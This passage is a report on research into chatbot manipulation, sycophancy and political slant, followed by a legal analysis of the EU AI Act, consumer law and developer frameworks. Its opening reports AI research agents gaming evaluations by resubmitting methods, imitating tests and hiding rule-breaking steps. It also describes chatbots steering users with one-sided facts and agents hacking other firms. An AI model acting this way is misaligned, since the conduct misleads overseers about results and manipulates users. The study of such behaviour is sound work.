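Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. If a model had started with a score of 40%, closing 85% of the gap to 100% would bring it to 91%. The comparison favours the agents because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results.

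The agents never saw the test questions, and for each failure the researchers kept one whole test secret. The top-scoring methods improved results on these secret tests for all ten failures. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, in longer simulated conversations. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so relying on a single benchmark is risky.

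The approach may also work on much more capable models. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. After this training, the early version scored close to the released model on the same ten failures.

The researchers caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. For example, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, imitated the test in their training data, or hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers excluded these runs, but they may have missed other cheating.

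A model with a perfect honesty score could still steer people by presenting only the true facts that favour one side, as the bypass chatbot did. Training that penalises false statements could push a model towards this kind of selection, because it scores better. Filters had a similar effect in the experiments with simulated users, where they sometimes made manipulation subtler. Secret tests reduce this risk, but they measure only the failures that someone thought to define. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), a review of possible protections, also considers monitoring a model's internal activity, known as its hidden states.

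Training against sycophancy can produce a model that refuses to admit its mistakes. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) tried to prevent this in *A3*, a project published on Anthropic's alignment blog, by training on two kinds of conversation. In one, the user wrongly rejects a correct answer and the model should hold firm. In the other, the user points out a real mistake and the model should accept the correction. An AI agent wrote the examples and adjusted how many of each kind went into the training.

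On an established test, the sycophancy rate of a small Qwen model fell from 68% to 42%, with little change in its general abilities. On new kinds of conversation that the agent had generated, the failure rate was only 5.3%. Although the tests differ, this gap is a reason to distrust results that come only from a developer's own examples. The same method was much less effective on a small Llama model, which lost other abilities more easily during training.

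The project also trained the Qwen model to be even-handed about politics, and its score on an outside test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. The training followed principles from Anthropic's neutrality evaluation, under which a good answer presents several opposing views without taking a side. Zhang and colleagues added factual and non-political questions that the model should answer plainly, because otherwise it could learn to hedge about everything.

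This definition of even-handedness works fairly well for a question like whether to tax wealth, although someone still has to decide which views the answer should include. It works less well for a voter who asks which party fits her views, because she wants a recommendation. A slant in such answers would appear as too many recommendations for one party, as it did in the German and Dutch tests. A developer's published neutrality score therefore measures the model's behaviour only on the kind of task the developer chose to test.

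Support for agency is even harder to define. A developer who trained a model to score well on HumanAgencyBench could produce an assistant that withholds advice people have freely chosen to seek. It would be better to also reward the model for respecting a user's decision to delegate, but it is rarely clear from a single message whether the user has chosen to delegate or is just unsure what to do.

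## Rules set by law and by AI developers

A company that profits from a slanted chatbot has little reason to reveal the slant or train it away unless the law requires it. The EU AI Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, two of the nine prohibited practices listed in the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the bans are narrow and probably do not cover most of the steering that researchers have measured.

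### The EU ban, condition by condition

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the bans. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
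2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect.
3. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to notice. The Commission also lists misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. The chatbot that mentioned only the benefits of a bypass did something similar. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

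The Commission applies the word "purposefully" to systems that learned to manipulate from their training text or from people's ratings, even if no human intended it, although the word seems to require intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban does not depend on intent. However, the Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The line between learned and incidental manipulation is unclear, and a court might give the word "purposefully" more weight than the Commission does.

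For the second and third conditions, regulators normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, a test from consumer law. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider one person's reaction instead. They only have to prove that the technique was likely to change someone's behaviour, not that it did. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. A shopper who does not know that the chatbot is selling something lacks part of that knowledge.

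Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effect on each individual must still be material. For example, the Commission says that a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking is not banned, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the Act prohibits process harm only where serious outcome harm is also likely.

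Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since they may already find such decisions harder. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

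### Three cases

The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to three kinds of AI system from the experiments and audits. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Condition | Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | Companion app that discourages leaving | Unintended political slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |
| Distorted behaviour | Yes | Yes, at least briefly | Possibly |
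| Impaired informed decision | Probably | Arguable | Possibly |
| Significant harm | No | Only if it causes serious distress or dependence | Probably not |
| Likely result | Not banned | Usually not banned for adults | Not banned |

The ban does not cover the bookshop chatbot because the harm it could do is too small. It swayed many readers, but at worst they would end up with a cheap e-book they did not enjoy. If the same techniques led people to take out ruinous loans, the loss could well be significant.

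The companion app is a closer case. Users can see that the companion is begging them to stay, but the ban also covers techniques that people notice and still cannot resist. Significant harm is harder to establish. The Commission says a companion app could cause it if emotional cues make users dependent and put them at risk of suicide. It does not object to an app merely because it is designed to be appealing and keeps people engaged. A few extra minutes of chat would not be enough, but psychological harm can build up over time, so a regulator would need evidence of how the app affects regular users over repeated use rather than in a single goodbye. The case against the app would be stronger if its users were children, because Article 5(1)(b) would apply and the Commission recommends a precautionary approach.

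A political slant that came from the training text is hard to call a technique, particularly if the developer tested for it and tried to reduce it. The Commission is less forgiving of accidental falsehoods in sensitive contexts such as elections, so a developer that promoted its chatbot as a voting guide would have a weaker defence. But it would still be hard to show the harm that the ban requires. Voting for one's second-best party is not a physical, psychological or financial injury, and the Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals. Even a deliberate political slant might therefore fall outside the ban.

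### Labels, systemic risks and the first investigations

Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell users they are dealing with an AI, and companies must label deepfakes and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add these marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which is lower than for prohibited practices.

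The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) explains that the duty to label AI-written text applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and only if no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label after an editor has checked it, even if the editor missed its slant.

None of these duties requires a company to reveal what it has told its chatbot to promote. Users learn that they are talking to an AI, which nearly all of them already know. In experiments, labels with only that information did not reduce persuasion.

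The Act also imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

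Developers must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they must reduce it and repeat the assessment until it is. The code covers influence on whole populations, which Article 5 handles poorly. But the developer makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, and a mild, unplanned slant hardly counts as a strategic distortion.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to check these judgements. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Office also enforces the bans and labelling rules for products that run on their maker's own model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities enforce them for most other products, such as a small bookshop's chatbot that runs on another company's model. The Associated Press reported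 that the Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies around the world (McNeil, 2026).

The Office also accepts complaints from the public, but people cannot report a slant they have not noticed. Its separate whistleblower tool may be more useful, because employees can see instructions that customers cannot.

The first known investigation concerns hacking rather than manipulation. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this in October as the first test of the rules. How regulators would apply the manipulation ban to an ordinary chatbot therefore remains largely open to interpretation.

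### Consumer law and companion chatbots

Consumer law poses a greater legal risk to the bookshop. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. As the European Commission notes, the directive does not require significant harm, and even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The directive could therefore cover a chatbot that praises sponsored books at length and adds warnings to their rivals. It also prohibits search results that conceal paid placement.

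A "Sponsored" label would probably fix the concealment, but readers in the experiment still favoured the labelled books. Whether the rest of the sales pitch was misleading would have to be assessed separately. The directive applies only to commercial practices, so it would not normally cover a political slant that nobody paid for.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. An undisclosed instruction to favour certain books could meet this test even without a false statement. The law predates chatbots, but regulators can apply it to them without a definition of AI manipulation.

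California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

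These rules address some of the worst dangers of companion apps, but they do not prohibit a companion from making an adult feel guilty about leaving. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against features that encouraged more use, including unpredictable rewards, but legislators dropped that requirement. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, also relies mainly on reminders and procedures for users at risk of suicide.

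China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules in December 2025, in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft prohibited companies from making emotional dependence a design goal and from using emotional traps or misleading information to induce unreasonable decisions. Companion services had to offer an easy way to exit and stop when the user asked to leave, and users had to receive a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The rule on leaving would prohibit some of the replies in the companion-app experiments, even without proof of serious harm. A final version could differ.

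### What developers promise

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for severe risks from advanced models. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an "exploratory" threshold in the framework for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. DeepMind tests for this capability with Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with human participants, and it has published the materials so that other researchers can repeat the experiments.

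In its framework, DeepMind commits to tracking a capability but does not promise that Gemini will never steer anyone. Outsiders can measure Gemini's influence on volunteers, but DeepMind decides what level of influence is dangerous. Its threshold is also too high to cover the bookshop chatbot or a modest political slant.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion among the risks the company tracked before releasing a model. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, reasoning that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The decision makes some sense for everyday steering,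 which would rarely cause harm on that scale, but a finding about persuasion no longer triggers the framework's safeguards. OpenAI still has to assess harmful manipulation for models covered by the EU code, which it has signed.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, is more relevant to everyday use. It prohibits a model from pursuing its own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis or leaving out relevant facts. This covers the one-sided account of the bypass better than a rule against false statements would. It applies less clearly when the agenda belongs to a business that has instructed the model.

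Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It sets out how Claude should behave and why, and the company uses it in training. Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Businesses can customise Claude but cannot make it act against its users' basic interests, for instance by creating false urgency to manipulate them. Claude should also help people reason for themselves, partly because it talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

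These are aims for training, and a model may not meet them. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released before publishing this version of the constitution, was among the models that promoted sponsored books when told to. Such promotion may not be against a reader's interests if the sponsored books are as good as the others. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when the company released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

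When a developer publishes rules for its model, anyone can use a set of test questions to check whether the model's answers follow them. It is much harder to find out whether the developer trained the model as described, or what a business has written in its system prompt. The AI Office can demand some of this information from developers in the EU, while independent researchers mostly depend on what companies choose to release.

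### Small effects on millions of people

In the laptop example, a slant cost each of a million buyers twenty euros. Under the Commission's guidelines, the number of victims can make a harm more serious, but a loss of twenty euros is probably not material enough for Article 5 to apply. American consumer law is more flexible. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy on unfairness, a small harm to many people can add up to a substantial injury. The agency must also show that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm and that benefits do not outweigh it. A hidden slant is hard for buyers to avoid, but better advice on other purchases might count in the company's favour.

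Neither approach works well for opinions, which have no price. The closest fit is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission added ChatGPT to the services that face these rules on 31 August 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, fundamental rights and users' well-being. It has until January 2027 to comply, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports.

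A regulator can therefore ask how ChatGPT affects an election without having to identify a voter who suffered significant harm. The law also requires yearly independent audits and gives approved researchers a way to request data, which could let outsiders check thousands of answers for a slant. However, the law's ban on deceptive interface design applies to online platforms, so it may not cover ChatGPT, which the Commission classified as a search engine.

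Even these rules address only part of common-source convergence. Each company assesses only its own service, but people can also converge because several companies' models make similar mistakes, as happened in the forecasting study. Each company could honestly report that its own model posed little risk, even if voters got much the same advice from all of them. The Dutch data protection authority avoided this problem by testing four chatbots with the same invented voters, which required no access to the chatbots' instructions. Regulators could repeat such tests before elections and publish the results.

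Similar answers are not always a problem. If people stop believing a false claim because several chatbots correct it, their opinions become more alike and more accurate. A regulator would need to show that this convergence had made decisions worse or removed useful disagreement. No law discussed here sets a standard for showing either.

### The case against broader rules

Lawmakers could remove the requirement of significant harm from Article 5, but the ban would then cover much more than hidden advertising. It might prohibit a chatbot that helps people quit smoking, even if most of its users were glad to have quit. A health service might hesitate to let a chatbot describe vividly what measles can do to an unvaccinated child, even though a parent might need to know this, because a regulator could call the description an appeal to fear.

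Companies facing large fines could respond by making their models refuse or hedge, which can make the models less useful. Safety training may be why participants in the DeepMind experiments found Gemini less helpful on health. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories were also deliberate attempts to change people's minds. A rule against AI persuasion would have to allow such conversations without letting a regulator approve only the conclusions it liked.

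The risk is greatest in politics, where someone would have to decide what a neutral answer is. The results of the German test of Gemini depended on how the researchers matched voters to parties, and reasonable people disagree about which views belong in a balanced answer. A government that could fine companies for slant would gain influence over what chatbots write about the government itself. China's draft included protections against emotional manipulation, but it also required training data to reflect "core socialist values". In the United States, a law that required political balance would also face a serious challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

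These objections are much weaker against rules on disclosure and testing. A bookshop that had to reveal its instruction to favour certain books could still recommend them. In the British experiment with a campaign chatbot, showing people the chatbot's instructions cut its influence by about half. Companies would object that their system prompts contain trade secrets. But a rule could require them to disclose publicly only paid promotion and the positions a chatbot is instructed to argue for, and let auditors see the rest. Disclosure would not reveal a slant the model learned in training, because nobody wrote it down. Auditors would have to compare large numbers of answers to find it, and they could publish their findings without prescribing what a chatbot should say.
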